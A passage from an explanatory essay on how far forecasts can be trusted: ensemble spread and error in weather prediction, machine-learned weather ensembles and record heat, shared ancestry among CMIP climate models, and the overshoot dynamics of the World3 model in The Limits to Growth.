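In a reliable ensemble the residual is zero. They applied this to two-day forecasts for the winter of 2020–21, using the height of the 250 hPa pressure level, roughly 10 km up. Over the east coast of North America the numbers, in metres, were approximately

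15² = 18² + 3² + 6² − 12².

The ensemble was about a third too wide. Its spread was 18 metres, and the error was 15 metres. Some of that error came from bias and from uncertainty about the truth, and a spread of about 13.4 metres would have accounted for the rest.

Rodwell and Wernli traced the excess spread to days when cyclones were forming. In their experiments on such cases, up to a quarter of the spread at day 2 came from the singular vectors, and they asked whether ECMWF should now reduce these. A comparison with three other centres gives some evidence that singular vectors contribute to the excess. ECMWF and the Japan Meteorological Agency both used them and had the most excess spread, but the four systems differed in many other ways.

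The 2018 study had found the opposite fault when a trough of low pressure lies over the Rocky Mountains with warm, moist air ahead of it. Large groups of thunderstorms can then develop and disturb the jet stream, and unusually bad forecasts for Europe often follow about six days after this pattern. In these cases the ensemble had too little spread in the jet stream, so its forecasts for Europe were probably overconfident when the outcome was least certain. Too much spread in some situations and too little in others can average out to a good match between spread and error.

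Users also need to know whether a narrower ensemble for a particular forecast means a smaller error. *A spread-versus-error framework to reliably quantify the potential for subseasonal windows* (Rupp, Spaeth and Birner) grouped ECMWF forecasts for two to six weeks ahead by their spread and plotted the squared error against the ensemble variance. The slope would ideally be 1, but it was 0.62 at a location in northern Europe and indistinguishable from zero in parts of eastern Canada.

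A low slope does not prove the model is at fault. In *Ensemble size effects on conditional reliability estimates*, Spaeth and Roberts (2026) generated artificial forecasts that were perfectly reliable by construction, and small ensembles still gave slopes below 1. When 11 members happen to be far apart, their wide spread is partly luck, so the typical error will be smaller than the spread suggests. But in eastern Canada the slope stayed near zero even with 100 members. Rupp and colleagues think the true uncertainty there varies too little from one forecast to the next for an ensemble to detect the differences.

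### Years ahead

Forecasts for seasons and years ahead use similar methods, but outcomes arrive much more slowly. Ho, Hawkins and colleagues (2013), in *Examining reliability of seasonal to decadal sea surface temperature forecasts*, tested the decadal forecasting system of the Met Office, Britain's weather service. They used forecasts for past dates, one starting each November from 1960 to 2005 and running for nine years. The system had three ensembles of nine members:

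- an initial-condition ensemble, with small random changes to the starting sea temperatures
- a perturbed-parameter ensemble, in which all members had the same observed starting state and eight of them had altered values for 29 atmospheric parameters
- a second perturbed-parameter ensemble that did not start from observations

In the first winter, the initial-condition ensemble was too narrow almost everywhere. Varying the parameters widened the spread by 10–30% in the first year, but the forecasts were still overconfident over large areas, especially in the tropical Pacific. The ensemble that did not use the observations was generally too wide.

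By the ninth year, the choice of ensemble hardly mattered. All three were significantly too wide at 65–75% of locations, and in the North Atlantic their spread was up to twice what it should have been. The cause was the climate model they all used, which simulated too much year-to-year variation in sea temperatures, by a factor of two or more in parts of the North Atlantic and North Pacific. When Ho and colleagues treated one model run as the "truth" and compared the others with it, the excess spread largely disappeared, which supports this explanation.

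A flaw in a model's structure can therefore make an ensemble underconfident as well as overconfident. Adding spread to correct overconfidence in the first winter could also make the forecasts for later years worse. Ho and colleagues removed the difference between the simulated and observed long-term trends before the test, so it covers natural fluctuations, not how well the model predicts warming.

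### The signal-to-noise paradox

Forecasts of the North Atlantic Oscillation (NAO) show another form of underconfidence. The NAO is roughly the difference in air pressure between Lisbon and Reykjavík, and it strongly affects European winters. In some forecasting systems, the ensemble mean correlates better with the real NAO than with individual members of the ensemble. Climate scientists call this the signal-to-noise paradox and measure it by the ratio of the two correlations, which should be 1.

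Suppose some predictable influence, such as ocean temperature, has a correlation of 0.5 with the real NAO but only 0.2 with the NAO in each model run. The rest of the variation is noise, and the NAO has a standard deviation of 1 in both. Averaging a very large ensemble cancels the noise and leaves the predictable part, so the ensemble mean has a correlation of 0.5 with the real NAO and 0.2 with each member, a ratio of 2.5.

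The spread-error test would barely detect the problem, because the spread is 0.98 and the error of the mean is 0.92, a ratio of 1.07. But the mean moves up and down far too little. If the forecaster multiplied its movements by 2.5, the error would drop to 0.87 and the spread could be reduced to match. Anyone who relied on the original ensemble would think the winter less predictable than it is.

Roberts and Vitart report that scientists do not agree on the cause. Some suspect that models respond too weakly to tropical events or the sea surface, and others emphasise statistics. An earlier analysis by Siegert and colleagues found, with more than 99% certainty, that the Met Office's seasonal forecasts underestimated the predictable part of the winter NAO.

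Chance can also produce the paradox. Roberts and Vitart calculated that if the true correlation is 0.2, a perfectly reliable ensemble of 100 members has about a one-in-three chance of showing a ratio above 1.5 after 30 forecasts, or 30 years of data at one forecast each winter. When they tested ECMWF forecasts from 80 dates between 2001 and 2020, the ratio was about 1.5 for the winter NAO averaged over days 16 to 45, and chance alone did not seem to explain it. But daily forecasts from a coarser version of the model, covering 3,120 dates from 1959 to 2023, gave a ratio close to 1. At this range, the paradox may be limited to certain periods or ways of averaging.

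Models that learn from past weather, rather than being built on physical equations, can also be overconfident. *Seasonal forecasting using the GenCast probabilistic machine learning model* (2025) reports this problem in GenCast, a Google DeepMind model of this kind.

### Machine-learned ensembles

Machine-learned weather models are neural networks trained on decades of weather records, usually ERA5, to predict the next state of the atmosphere from the current one. On 1 July 2025, ECMWF (2025) put an ensemble of 51 such forecasts, AIFS ENS, into daily use alongside its physics-based ensemble. Both ensembles use the same methods to perturb their starting states. AIFS ENS does better on most measures of accuracy and reliability, according to ECMWF's *Machine Learning Process for AIFS ENS*. For wind near the surface, however, the physics-based ensemble agreed better with weather stations in the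 comparison in ECMWF's *AIFS ENS becomes operational*.

Developers often train these networks on a score that rewards good probability forecasts, but that doesn't guarantee calibration. In *Stochastic climate emulation at reduced cost with ACE2.5-ERA5* (2026), the main model's spread was within 4% of its error from day 3 onwards for every quantity tested. A variant had 15% too much spread in the 500 hPa height at day 3. The regional model in *HRRRCast* (2025) had a spread only about 0.6 times its error. Its spread came from random noise inside the network, and its developers planned to vary the starting states as well.

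An ensemble can also be well calibrated at each location but badly calibrated for regional averages. *Stochastically Perturbed Weights* (2026) describes ensembles made by randomly changing the weights of neural networks that normally give a single forecast. At day 10, the spread at individual grid points was within about 11% of the error in all four ensembles. For averages over large areas, the spread in three of the four was 1.6 to 3.2 times the error. The members' departures from the ensemble mean were too similar from place to place, so they did not cancel in the average. A power company using such forecasts to plan for national demand would get a poor estimate of its risk, even if the forecasts looked reliable for every town.

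### Record-breaking weather

Record-breaking weather is a hard test for a model that has learned only from past weather. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, found that leading machine-learned models underestimated how often records were broken and by how much. The underestimate grew with the margin by which the record was broken. The models also tended to fail on the same events, which Zhang and colleagues thought might be because the models shared training data.

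Those models gave single forecasts, however, and were trained to minimise squared error, which favours the average of the possible outcomes. If tomorrow's high is equally likely to be 37 °C or 41 °C, the forecast with the smallest expected squared error is 39 °C, even if the network has learned that 41 °C is possible. How the models compare also depends on the score used. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, found that the physics-based model tended to score better when they counted only the extremes that occurred, while the machine-learned models generally did better when false alarms also counted.

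Ensembles avoid this difficulty because they can give the 41 °C outcome its own probability. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared two machine-learned ensembles, GenCast and WeatherNext 2, with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for temperatures over land in 2022. The ECMWF ensemble was overconfident, with a spread only 65–70% as large as its error at short range and 88% as large at day 5. The match between spread and error out to day 10 was for the flow high above the ground. Heat records occurred 48% more often than the ECMWF ensemble's three-day forecasts implied. The frequency of records was within about 6% of what the machine-learned ensembles forecast.

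Between 39% and 45% of the record temperatures were above every member of ECMWF's ensemble, compared with 9–21% for the machine-learned ensembles. Even for a perfect ensemble, this share would be higher than the usual 2%, because choosing the records afterwards favours surprising outcomes. ECMWF's forecast for London on 19 July 2022 became more confident and less accurate as the day approached. By 36 hours ahead, all its members were below the observed temperature, while the machine-learned ensembles still gave that temperature a substantial probability.

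The size of the advantage depends on which data the forecasts are checked against. Wessel and colleagues mainly used ECMWF's own estimates of the weather, which contain 795,818 record-breaking cases for 2022. The ERA5 reanalysis contains 622,799, and only 317,268 cases are in both. The machine-learned ensembles had no consistent lead when checked against ERA5. They were ahead again when checked against thermometers at 5,778 weather stations, but about half of the station records were still above every member of their ensembles, compared with 62–63% for ECMWF.

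There is little evidence on how well ensembles forecast the most extreme records. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) tested four machine-learned ensembles against ERA5 and found them better than ECMWF's ensemble for heat and cold at almost every lead time, with mixed results for wind. But only 28 cases in 2022 broke a heat record by more than two local standard deviations, and some of these probably belonged to the same heatwaves. Two days ahead, two of the machine-learned ensembles forecast such extremes more than twice as often as they occurred, and the other two forecast them about a third less often than they occurred. ECMWF's ensemble forecast them eight times as often as they occurred, though differences between its model's climate and ERA5 may explain part of the excess. These results are good evidence against a general inability to forecast records,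 but they do not show that the probabilities for the rarest events are right.

### Why past errors are a good guide

Weather forecasters have an unusual amount of evidence about their own mistakes. ECMWF runs its 50-member ensemble four times a day, or 1,460 times a year, to forecast up to 15 days ahead (ECMWF, 2025). Each run covers the whole globe, and its forecasts can all be checked within about two weeks. Neighbouring places and successive days have similar weather, so there are far fewer independent tests than forecasts, but there are enough to check the ensemble's spread separately for storms, clear skies, seasons and regions.

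Past errors are more useful if the atmosphere behaves similarly from year to year. Wessel and colleagues tested how well past errors could correct later forecasts by applying a simple statistical correction to ECMWF's ensemble. For each location, they used forecasts from 2018 and 2019 to work out how to adjust the mean and variance, then applied the same adjustments in 2022. The corrected forecasts scored 14% better three days ahead, and the share of heat records that exceeded every ensemble member fell from 39–45% to 9–16%.

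The correction worked less well for the probability of a record, turning ECMWF's underestimate into an overestimate. Records occurred only 72% as often as the corrected forecasts implied. Errors on ordinary days are a weaker guide to rare events, and a warming climate produces more heat outside the past range.

Forecasters also change their models, which can make old error statistics obsolete. So they run the new version on past dates to measure its errors without waiting years for new weather. Roberts and Vitart did this for 3,120 dates.

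## Climate projections from models with shared ancestry

Weather services can check their forecasts within two weeks, but climate projections take decades to check, so climate scientists depend more on comparing models with one another. Many of these models share code, even when they come from different countries, so agreement among dozens of them is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

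### An ensemble of volunteers

The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP) has organised these comparisons since 1995. It sets common experiments, such as simulating the climate since 1850 with the observed rise in greenhouse gases. Modelling centres run the experiments and put the results in a shared archive, which the IPCC relies on heavily for its reports. *Developing Guidelines for Working with Multi-Model Ensembles in CMIP* (Katzenberger, Perez-Carrasquilla et al., 2025) counts more than 84 models from at least 43 institutes.

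CMIP accepts every model whose runs follow its rules, so climate scientists call it an "ensemble of opportunity". Merrifield, Brunner and colleagues (2023), in *Climate model Selection by Independence, Performance, and Spread*, contrast it with a representative sample, which might consist of distinct models that each simulate the Earth in a different but plausible way and contribute the same number of runs. In CMIP6, the project's sixth phase, some models contributed a single run and others contributed 50. Several centres entered more than one version of their model under different names, and some newer groups entered a version of another group's model.

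Each centre also submits its best guess. It has little reason to submit a model it considers possible but unlikely, so even a large ensemble can miss the edges of the plausible range.

### How code spreads

Modelling teams often start from a copy of an existing model and change parts of it, which programmers call forking. Kuma, Bender and Jönsson (2022), in *Climate model code genealogy and its relation to climate feedbacks and sensitivity*, used publications, CMIP's records and the centres' websites to trace the descent of 167 models, 114 of which had taken part in CMIP. They followed the atmospheric part of each model, because differences in how models simulate clouds cause most of the disagreement about future warming. They identified 14 families, each descended from one early model. (A 2023 version of the paper gives 12 main families.)

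The three largest families accounted for about 70% of the model configurations in CMIP6, compared with 52% in CMIP5 and 50% in CMIP3. The largest, with 32 configurations, descends from the American Community Climate Model (CCM), whose code is public. Another 27 configurations descend from ECMWF's weather model, which many European centres are licensed to use, and 12 from a model by Britain's Hadley Centre. Canadian and Russian teams kept their code private, and hardly anyone else uses it. A family's share of CMIP6 therefore depends partly on how easily other teams could get its code, which is a poor guide to whether its physics is right.

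The 70% figure also depends on how model families are defined. The CCM and ECMWF models share an ancestor, but their lines separated in the 1980s and have since become large and diverse, so Kuma and colleagues treated them as two families. Counted as one family, they would make up nearly 60% of CMIP6.

### Climate sensitivity

Shared code matters for a forecast only if related models give related answers. The usual way to test this is to compare the models' equilibrium climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Measuring it in a model takes thousands of simulated years. *Climate Model Genealogy and Its Relationship to Modelled Climate Properties* (Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium, 2024) describes the shortcut most researchers use. They suddenly quadruple the carbon dioxide, run the model for 150 years and estimate the sensitivity from the warming so far.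 This estimate is called the *effective* climate sensitivity.

It is roughly

sensitivity = F / λ,

where F is the extra heating from doubled carbon dioxide, in watts per square metre, and λ is the extra heat that the planet loses to space for each degree of warming. The CMIP6 averages are F = 3.52 and λ = 1.02, which gives about 3.5 °C.

Clouds affect λ because a warmer world may have more or fewer of them to reflect sunlight. If a change in the cloud formulas lowers λ by 0.4, the sensitivity rises to 5.7 °C, but if it raises λ by 0.4, the sensitivity falls only to 2.5 °C. Cloud errors that shift λ equally in either direction therefore produce a long tail of very sensitive models, which raises the ensemble average. The mean of the individual CMIP6 sensitivities is 3.78 °C.

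### One vote per family

Merrifield and colleagues looked for related models by comparing their output. For every pair of runs, they measured the difference between the maps of average temperature and sea-level air pressure for 1905–2005. They left out regions where all the models look alike and regions with large natural fluctuations. They counted models as a family if the models differed less from one another than from any other model and if the typical difference within the group was below a threshold. The threshold was a matter of judgement, so they also checked the families against what modellers had published about their code.

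A CMIP6 sample of 218 simulations came from 37 named models, which fell into 19 independent groups. One group contained British, Korean and Australian models that all used the same Hadley Centre atmosphere model. The older CMIP5 ensemble had only 75 simulations from 29 named models, but these fell into 20 groups, so the number of independent groups had not grown with the number of simulations.

They then picked one model at random from each family, recalculated the distribution of climate sensitivity, and repeated this 10,000 times.

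| CMIP6 climate sensitivity (°C) | One vote per named model | One vote per family |
|---|---|---|
| 25th percentile | 3.00 | 2.85 |
| Median | 3.87 | 3.44 |
| 75th percentile | 4.72 | 4.29 |
| 95th percentile | about 5.4 | about 5.4 |

The median climate sensitivity in CMIP6 fell by 0.43 °C without any change to the models. The same procedure lowered the CMIP5 median by only 0.11 °C, because the model families in CMIP5 were smaller and more evenly spread. Applying it to both generations removed more than 60% of the difference between their medians. Much of the apparent rise in climate sensitivity from CMIP5 to CMIP6 therefore came from extra copies of sensitive models.

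Kuma and colleagues reached a similar result using the models' code ancestry. They gave each founding model equal weight and divided that weight among its descendants at every branch, which shrank the difference between the CMIP5 and CMIP6 average sensitivities from 0.47 °C to 0.06 °C. The close match is partly luck, because the differences in F and in λ both grew but offset each other. Weighting each institute or each country equally, a seemingly similar correction, made the two generations' feedbacks differ more than they did without weighting.

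Models with a common ancestor do not always behave similarly. All six Hadley descendants were more sensitive than the CMIP6 average, and all five descendants of a model from the University of California, Los Angeles, were less sensitive. But the 17 CCM descendants and 14 ECMWF descendants were spread widely on both sides of the average. The Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium points out that every team tunes its own parameters, which can change a model's behaviour substantially. Counting each of the three largest families as a single model would therefore overstate how alike their members are. Kuma and colleagues cite an estimate by Pennell and Reichler that 24 CMIP3 models were equivalent to about eight independent ones.

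### The models that ran hot

In CMIP6, 17 of the 37 models had a climate sensitivity above 4 °C, compared with 5 of 29 in CMIP5. Counting model families rather than individual models could not show whether such high values were credible. It left the 95th percentile unchanged because two models from different groups, one American and one Canadian, both had sensitivities above 5 °C.

According to Kuma and colleagues, the IPCC's 2021 report stopped using model averages to estimate climate sensitivity. Instead, it combined several lines of evidence from outside the ensemble, including studies of individual feedbacks, the warming since the nineteenth century and the climates of the distant past. Sherwood and colleagues had taken a similar approach in 2020. Several CMIP6 models have sensitivities above the range that the IPCC derived this way.

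This approach works because errors in a model's code don't affect thermometer readings or evidence from ice-age climates, although scientists need models of some kind to interpret them. Scientists have much less outside evidence to draw on when they project summer rainfall in one region. In other parts of the same report, the IPCC still used a plain average of all the models, and Kuma and colleagues cite a warning by the journalist Paul Voosen that including the hot models can give wrong results.

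### Simulated and observed trends

Satellites have observed the Earth for more than 45 years, long enough to test many simulated trends. These tests usually give the models the greenhouse gases, volcanic eruptions and pollution that actually occurred, so they test how well the models simulate the climate's response, not how well anyone forecasts emissions. Simpson, Shaw and colleagues (2025), in *Confronting Earth System Model trends with observations*, reviewed 27 trends and classed ten as successes, seven as partial successes, six as discrepancies and four as too uncertain to judge. In the partial successes, the models got the direction right but the size wrong, or may have been right for the wrong reasons.

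| Trend | Models | Observations |
|---|---|---|
| Global surface temperature | Rises | Rises at a similar rate |
| Heaviest rainfall, worldwide | Becomes more intense | Becomes more intense, by a broadly similar amount |
| Total water vapour in the air | Rises | Rises by a similar amount |
| Temperature difference between the western and eastern tropical Pacific | Usually shrinks | Has grown |
| Southern Ocean since 1979 | Warms and loses sea ice | Cooled slightly and gained sea ice, until a sudden recent loss |
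| Humidity near the ground in dry regions | Rises | Has not risen |
| Earth's energy imbalance since 2001 | Grows | Has grown faster |

These counts don't measure how often the models are right. Simpson and colleagues note that discrepancies are probably easier to publish than successes, and that researchers who test enough regions and variables will find some discrepancies by chance.

The success with global temperature is the most impressive, because coarse models from the 1970s and 1980s predicted the warming before most of it happened. They also predicted that land and the Arctic would warm faster than the rest of the planet.

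The models' worst error is in the tropical Pacific. Most models simulate faster warming in the east than in the west, but since 1979 the west has warmed faster and part of the east has cooled. Simpson and colleagues compared the observed change with 495 simulations from CMIP6 and from large initial-condition ensembles, which include the natural fluctuations that the models simulate. Only one simulation had a trend as strong as the best estimate from the observations, and only 20 reached the lowest estimate.

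*Reflections on science session 1.2* (CMIP, 2026), a summary of a 2026 meeting, describes one possible reason models simulate the Pacific trends poorly. Many models produce a band of heavy rain south of the equator in the eastern Pacific that does not exist in reality. Robb Jnglin Wills argued at the meeting that this false rain band stops cooling at higher latitudes from spreading into the tropics. Models with finer grids tend to reduce this problem and simulate the Pacific trends better, but few teams have been able to run them. If this explanation is right, the models share the error because they share a coarse grid, and choosing one model from each family would not remove it.

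The error in the Southern Ocean may be related to the one in the tropical Pacific. When researchers artificially cool the Southern Ocean in a model, the cooling spreads towards the tropical Pacific. There is also evidence that the tropical Pacific influences the Southern Ocean, so scientists do not yet know which region the errors start in.

Earth's energy imbalance, the difference between the energy the planet absorbs from the Sun and the energy it radiates to space, drives further warming. According to Live Science's *Earth's energy imbalance is much more extreme than climate models show* (2026), the imbalance has more than doubled in two decades and reached 1.8 watts per square metre in 2023, twice what the models estimated. Seiji Yukimoto of Japan's Meteorological Research Institute and his colleagues compared 15 models with satellite data for 2001 to 2024. In the models, Earth absorbed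 too little sunlight, particularly after 2010.

At the CMIP meeting, Ko Tsuchida showed that model runs contain sudden jumps like the one in 2023 when the tropical Pacific switches from a long cool phase to a warm one. This makes the 2023 jump less puzzling, but it does not explain why the simulated imbalance has grown too slowly for over a decade.

### Reasons for a mismatch

A climate model can disagree with observations even if it responds correctly to greenhouse gases. Simpson and colleagues list an incorrect response as one of five possible explanations for a mismatch, and the other four have each turned out to matter in some cases.

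The model may simulate natural variability incorrectly. If its fluctuations are too small, the observed trend can fall outside the ensemble even when the model's response to greenhouse gases is correct.

The inputs to climate models may be wrong. CMIP5 models did not reproduce a weakening of summer storms in the Northern Hemisphere, but CMIP6 models did. An experiment with one model suggests that better figures for air pollution led to the improvement.

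The observations may also be wrong. For years, satellites and weather balloons showed much less warming high above the tropics than models did. Improved records now agree better with the models, although most simulations still show too much warming. The records remain uncertain, and a recent revision sharply lowered the warming in the dataset that had shown the most.

Finally, researchers may compare models with observations unfairly. Some had reported that extreme winter cold was becoming more common in the Northern Hemisphere, contrary to the models. Blackport and colleagues found that this apparent increase came from changes over time in which places had data. After they accounted for this, both the observations and the models showed a decline.

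These explanations lead to very different forecasts of the energy imbalance. Cuts in air pollution from China and from shipping have reduced the particles that help form bright, reflective clouds. If models underestimate this effect, the imbalance should grow more slowly once pollution levels off. If clouds are instead reacting to the warming itself, the imbalance could keep growing and the planet could warm faster than expected. Yukimoto told Live Science that his results contradict this more worrying explanation. Tianle Yuan, a NASA scientist who was not involved in the study, thought the analysis was solid but said that uncertainties remain.

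A model's match with past observations can also be misleading. CMIP5 models seemed to reproduce the loss of Arctic sea ice, but only the runs with too much global warming lost as much ice as the real Arctic. Chad Thackeray reported at the CMIP meeting that models match the observed increase in extreme rainfall when they simulate their own oceans, but produce too small an increase when given observed sea temperatures. One error may be hiding another, so the match with the past is weaker evidence about the future than it appears.

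### When agreement counts as evidence

Climate modellers often treat agreement among models as a reason for confidence. Pirtle, Meyer and Hamilton (2010), in *What Does It Mean When Climate Models Agree?*, objected that they did so without evaluating whether the models were independent. *When Climate Models Agree* (2011), by the philosopher Wendy Parker, examines several arguments for concluding that a prediction is probably true because models agree on it, and finds that today's climate models do not meet the conditions for any of them.

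One of these arguments uses Bayes' rule. Agreement supports a prediction to the extent that it is more likely if the prediction is true than if it is false:

odds after agreement = odds before × P(agreement | true) / P(agreement | false).

Suppose a prediction starts at even odds, and each of five models gives the right answer 70% of the time. If their errors are independent and all five support the prediction, the odds rise to (0.7/0.3)⁵, or about 69 to 1. If the five are copies of one model, the odds rise only to 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3 to 1.

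Suppose the models are separate, but there is a 10% chance of a common fault that makes all five support the prediction whether or not it is true. The odds fall from 69 to 1 to about 2.5 to 1, hardly better than a single model. A small chance of a shared fault can therefore cancel most of the benefit of using more models. The false rain band in the Pacific shows that such faults occur in models from different families.

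Another argument is that a broad enough ensemble will probably include at least one model that gets the question right, so a prediction shared by every member is probably true. This argument requires either a thorough sample of the plausible models or a deliberate search for models that give different answers. CMIP does neither, and nobody knows how wide the range of plausible models is.

Parker's conclusion is only about agreement between models, so it doesn't make global warming doubtful. Evidence from outside the models, including laboratory measurements of how carbon dioxide absorbs heat, strongly supports the main cause of the warming. Models that share this mechanism but differ in many details have also reproduced a wide range of past changes, such as warming near the surface with cooling in the stratosphere. Their success supports the mechanism and the predictions that depend mainly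 on it, such as continued warming as carbon dioxide rises. It gives much less support to predictions that depend on the details, such as the pattern of warming in the Pacific.

Agreement is also more informative when each new method could have exposed a particular mistake. *Climate Science* (Parker 2024) applies this idea, which comes from the philosopher Jonah Schupbach, to measurements of past warming. Weather stations might show warming because cities have grown around them, but city growth would not affect readings from ships and buoys. When those readings also show warming, they rule out that explanation. Agreement between two climate models with the same cloud code cannot rule out an error in that code.

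Dethier accepts Parker's conclusion in general but makes an exception for questions with mutually exclusive answers, such as whether a region will become wetter or drier. Agreement is less reliable when the competing answers overlap. If every model projects more than 2 °C of warming, for example, that result is consistent with actual warming of either 2.1 °C or 4 °C. Dethier adds that the problem is relying on agreement, and that there should be more informative ways to use the same models.

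### Weighting the models

An alternative to model democracy is to weight models differently. The ClimWIP method, which Merrifield and colleagues refined, gives less weight to models that are far from the observations or have close relatives in the ensemble. Early versions measured both properties with the same data. Critics pointed out that this could reduce the weight of models that had improved, because models become more alike as they approach the truth. Later versions use separate data for each property.

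Merrifield and colleagues also developed a method for people who can use only a few models, such as planners who need detailed projections for Europe. It selects sets of three to five models based on how much importance the user gives to independence, accuracy and a wide range of outcomes. The selection depends on these priorities, so the user has to decide, for example, whether including a doubtful model is worse than missing an extreme outcome.

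Every method of weighting can go wrong. A model may match today's climate because its errors cancel, and a good match today does not guarantee the right trend. Weighting by accuracy may also discard unusual but plausible models, which makes the range too narrow. Weighting by independence can penalise a model that many teams copied because it was good. Kuma and colleagues cite a comparison by Haughton and colleagues in which weighting by accuracy improved the ensemble's average but made its estimate of the variance worse, while weighting by independence improved both. This result favours correcting for shared ancestry before weighting by accuracy.

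### Choosing a policy without averaging

Manski, Sanstad and DeCanio (2021), in *Addressing Partial Identification in Climate Modeling and Policy Analysis*, propose to stop weighting the models. They treat the choice of climate model as a problem of partial identification, an idea from economics. A quantity is partially identified if the data and credible assumptions narrow it to a range but cannot pinpoint it, however much data of the same kind researchers collect. Manski argues that scientists should then report the whole range, even though many people prefer a single number.

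A government still has to choose a policy, and Manski and colleagues recommend using the minimax-regret rule. A policy's regret under a given model is how much more it costs than the best policy under that model. The rule selects the policy whose largest regret across the models is smallest.

Suppose a government has three options and two credible climate models, a cool one with low sensitivity and a hot one with high sensitivity. The cost of each option includes both the emissions cuts and the damage from warming.

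| Policy | Cost if the cool model is right | Cost if the hot model is right | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light cuts | 3 | 20 | 9 |
| Medium cuts | 5 | 13 | 2 |
| Deep cuts | 9 | 11 | 6 |

Medium cuts have the smallest maximum regret, costing 2 more than the best option under either model. Under maximin, a more cautious rule that ranks policies only by their worst outcomes, deep cuts are the best choice because their cost never exceeds 11.

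Averaging the two models also favours medium cuts, with an average cost of 9 compared with 10 for deep cuts. But suppose four other teams copy the hot model and submit it under new names. The average cost over all six models is then 11.7 for medium cuts and 10.7 for deep cuts, so averaging now favours deep cuts, although nobody has learned anything about the climate. Minimax regret still selects medium cuts, because copies of a model add no new regrets.

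Manski and colleagues applied the rule with a simple integrated assessment model, which combines a climate model with a model of the economy. They later extended it to disagreement about the discount rate, which economists use to reduce the value of future costs and benefits. *Credible Discourse on Climate Policy* acknowledges that this work still left out uncertainty about future emissions without new policies, the cost of cutting them and the damage from warming. The work also measured welfare by the world's total output, regardless of who receives it.

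The rule avoids weights but still needs a list of credible models, and extreme models can strongly influence the result. Adding a third model to the example, with costs of 60, 40 and 25 for light, medium and deep cuts, raises the largest regret for medium cuts to 15. The largest regret for deep cuts stays at 6, so the decision changes to deep cuts. The government would have to decide whether the third model is credible before using the rule, much as the IPCC had to decide what to do with the models that ran hot.

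## World3 and The Limits to Growth

In *The Limits to Growth*, Meadows, Meadows and colleagues (1972) at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) used a model called World3 to simulate the world's population and economy up to 2100. They ran it under many different assumptions, and growth gave way to decline before 2100 in every run without deliberate limits on population and industry. All the runs shared the same basic equations, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. Climate modellers can build on well-tested laws of physics, but nobody has comparable laws for how the world's population and economy develop.

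### From World2 to World3

The Club of Rome, an international group of scientists, officials and business people, wanted a study of how the world's major problems interact. *Limits to Growth Revisited* (Hecox, 1976) describes how Jay Forrester of MIT proposed using system dynamics, a method he had developed for modelling factories and cities. Forrester's world model, World2, had five main variables: population, natural resources, industrial capital, agricultural capital and pollution. Dennis Meadows, a colleague at MIT, then led the team that expanded World2 into World3.

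Hecox quotes a 1971 news report that none of the team's changes had made a major difference to the crisis forecasts. But World3 was developed from World2, so their agreement is weak evidence, just as agreement between climate models from the same family is.

World3 has about a hundred causal links, many of which form feedback loops, chains of cause and effect that return to their starting point. Two positive loops drive growth. In one, more people have more children, who later have children of their own. In the other, factories produce machines for new factories, which produce more machines.

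Negative feedback loops slow growth. A larger population has less food per person, which raises the death rate. As industry grows, it uses up ores and fuels, so mining takes more capital and leaves less for replacing worn-out factories. Industry and farming also cause pollution, which reduces harvests and shortens lives.

Several of these effects take years to appear. A baby takes about 15 years to reach childbearing age, and some pollutants take up to 20 years to make people ill. Even after fertility falls to the replacement level, a population can keep growing for up to 70 years because so many of its members are young.

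The team had little data for some of the links in the model. They assumed, for example, that pollution at ten times the 1970 level would barely reduce life expectancy, while 100 times would reduce it greatly. They tried other curves and kept this one because the choice did not change the model's general behaviour.

### The standard run and its variants

The standard run assumes that people and economies keep behaving as they did from 1900 to 1970. In 1970, about 95% of the 1900 stock of resources remains, enough for 250 years at the 1970 rate of use. Industry keeps growing until mining takes so much capital that investment can no longer replace what wears out. Industrial output then falls, and so does the supply of fertiliser, fuel and medical care. The population keeps growing until hunger and poor health care raise the death rate.

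Meadows and colleagues then doubled the resources in the model, in case they had underestimated them. Industry grew larger and produced so much pollution that the death rate rose abruptly and food production fell. In later runs they added technologies, most of them starting in the simulated year 1975.

| Changes to the standard run | What ends growth |
|---|---|
| None | Resource depletion |
| Twice the resources | Pollution |
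| Twice the resources, and recycling that cuts the need for new materials by three-quarters | Pollution |
| The same, with three-quarters less pollution per unit of output | Food shortage |
| The same, with doubled crop yields | Pollution |
| Recycling and pollution control, with perfect birth control instead of higher yields | Food shortage, about 20 years later |
| All of these together | Soil erosion, resource depletion and pollution |

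A short calculation shows why doubling the resources helps so little. If a stock would last S years at today's rate of use, and use grows at a rate r, the stock lasts

T = ln(1 + rS) / r years.

If use grows 4% a year, a stock that would last 250 years at constant use lasts only 60. Doubling the stock extends this to 76 years. If recycling also cuts use by three-quarters, the doubled stock lasts 110 years.

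### Why almost any numbers give overshoot

The runs agree because they combine compound growth, limits that do not keep rising, and delayed responses. Suppose production grows at a rate r and becomes harmful above a level K, but the harm takes τ years to appear. Production keeps growing during those years and peaks at

K × e^(rτ).

With a growth rate r of 4% and a delay τ of 20 years, the peak is 2.2 times the safe level K. Doubling K delays the peak by 17 years, but the peak is still 2.2 times the new K. Halving the growth rate reduces the peak to 1.5 times K, and shortening the delay to five years instead reduces it to 1.2 times K. A modeller could draw a million combinations of r, K and τ at random and find overshoot in all of them, because r and τ are always positive and the formula then always gives a peak above K.

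In World3 the pressure builds up gradually, which makes a smooth landing possible. A standard equation for a gradual but delayed response is

dN/dt = r·N(t)·[1 − N(t − τ)/K],

where N(t) is the size of the population or economy at time t. N levels off smoothly if r × τ is below about 0.37 and overshoots if it is higher. World industrial production grew by 7% a year from 1963 to 1968. At that rate, a delay of little more than five years is enough to cause overshoot.

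Overshoot turns into collapse when it destroys something that production depends on. A herd of deer that outgrows its range can strip the vegetation, so the land then supports fewer deer. In World3, industry uses up nonrenewable ores, and intensive farming erodes the soil.

Meadows and colleagues could prevent the collapse in World3 by weakening its positive feedback loops. When they held the population constant from 1975 but let industry grow, industry still collapsed as resources ran out. When they also stopped the growth of industrial capital in 1985, output declined slowly as resources ran down, rather than collapsing suddenly. Adding resource-saving technology made the result much more stable. They concluded that society should limit growth deliberately. Their critics changed the model's limits instead.

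### Limits that keep rising

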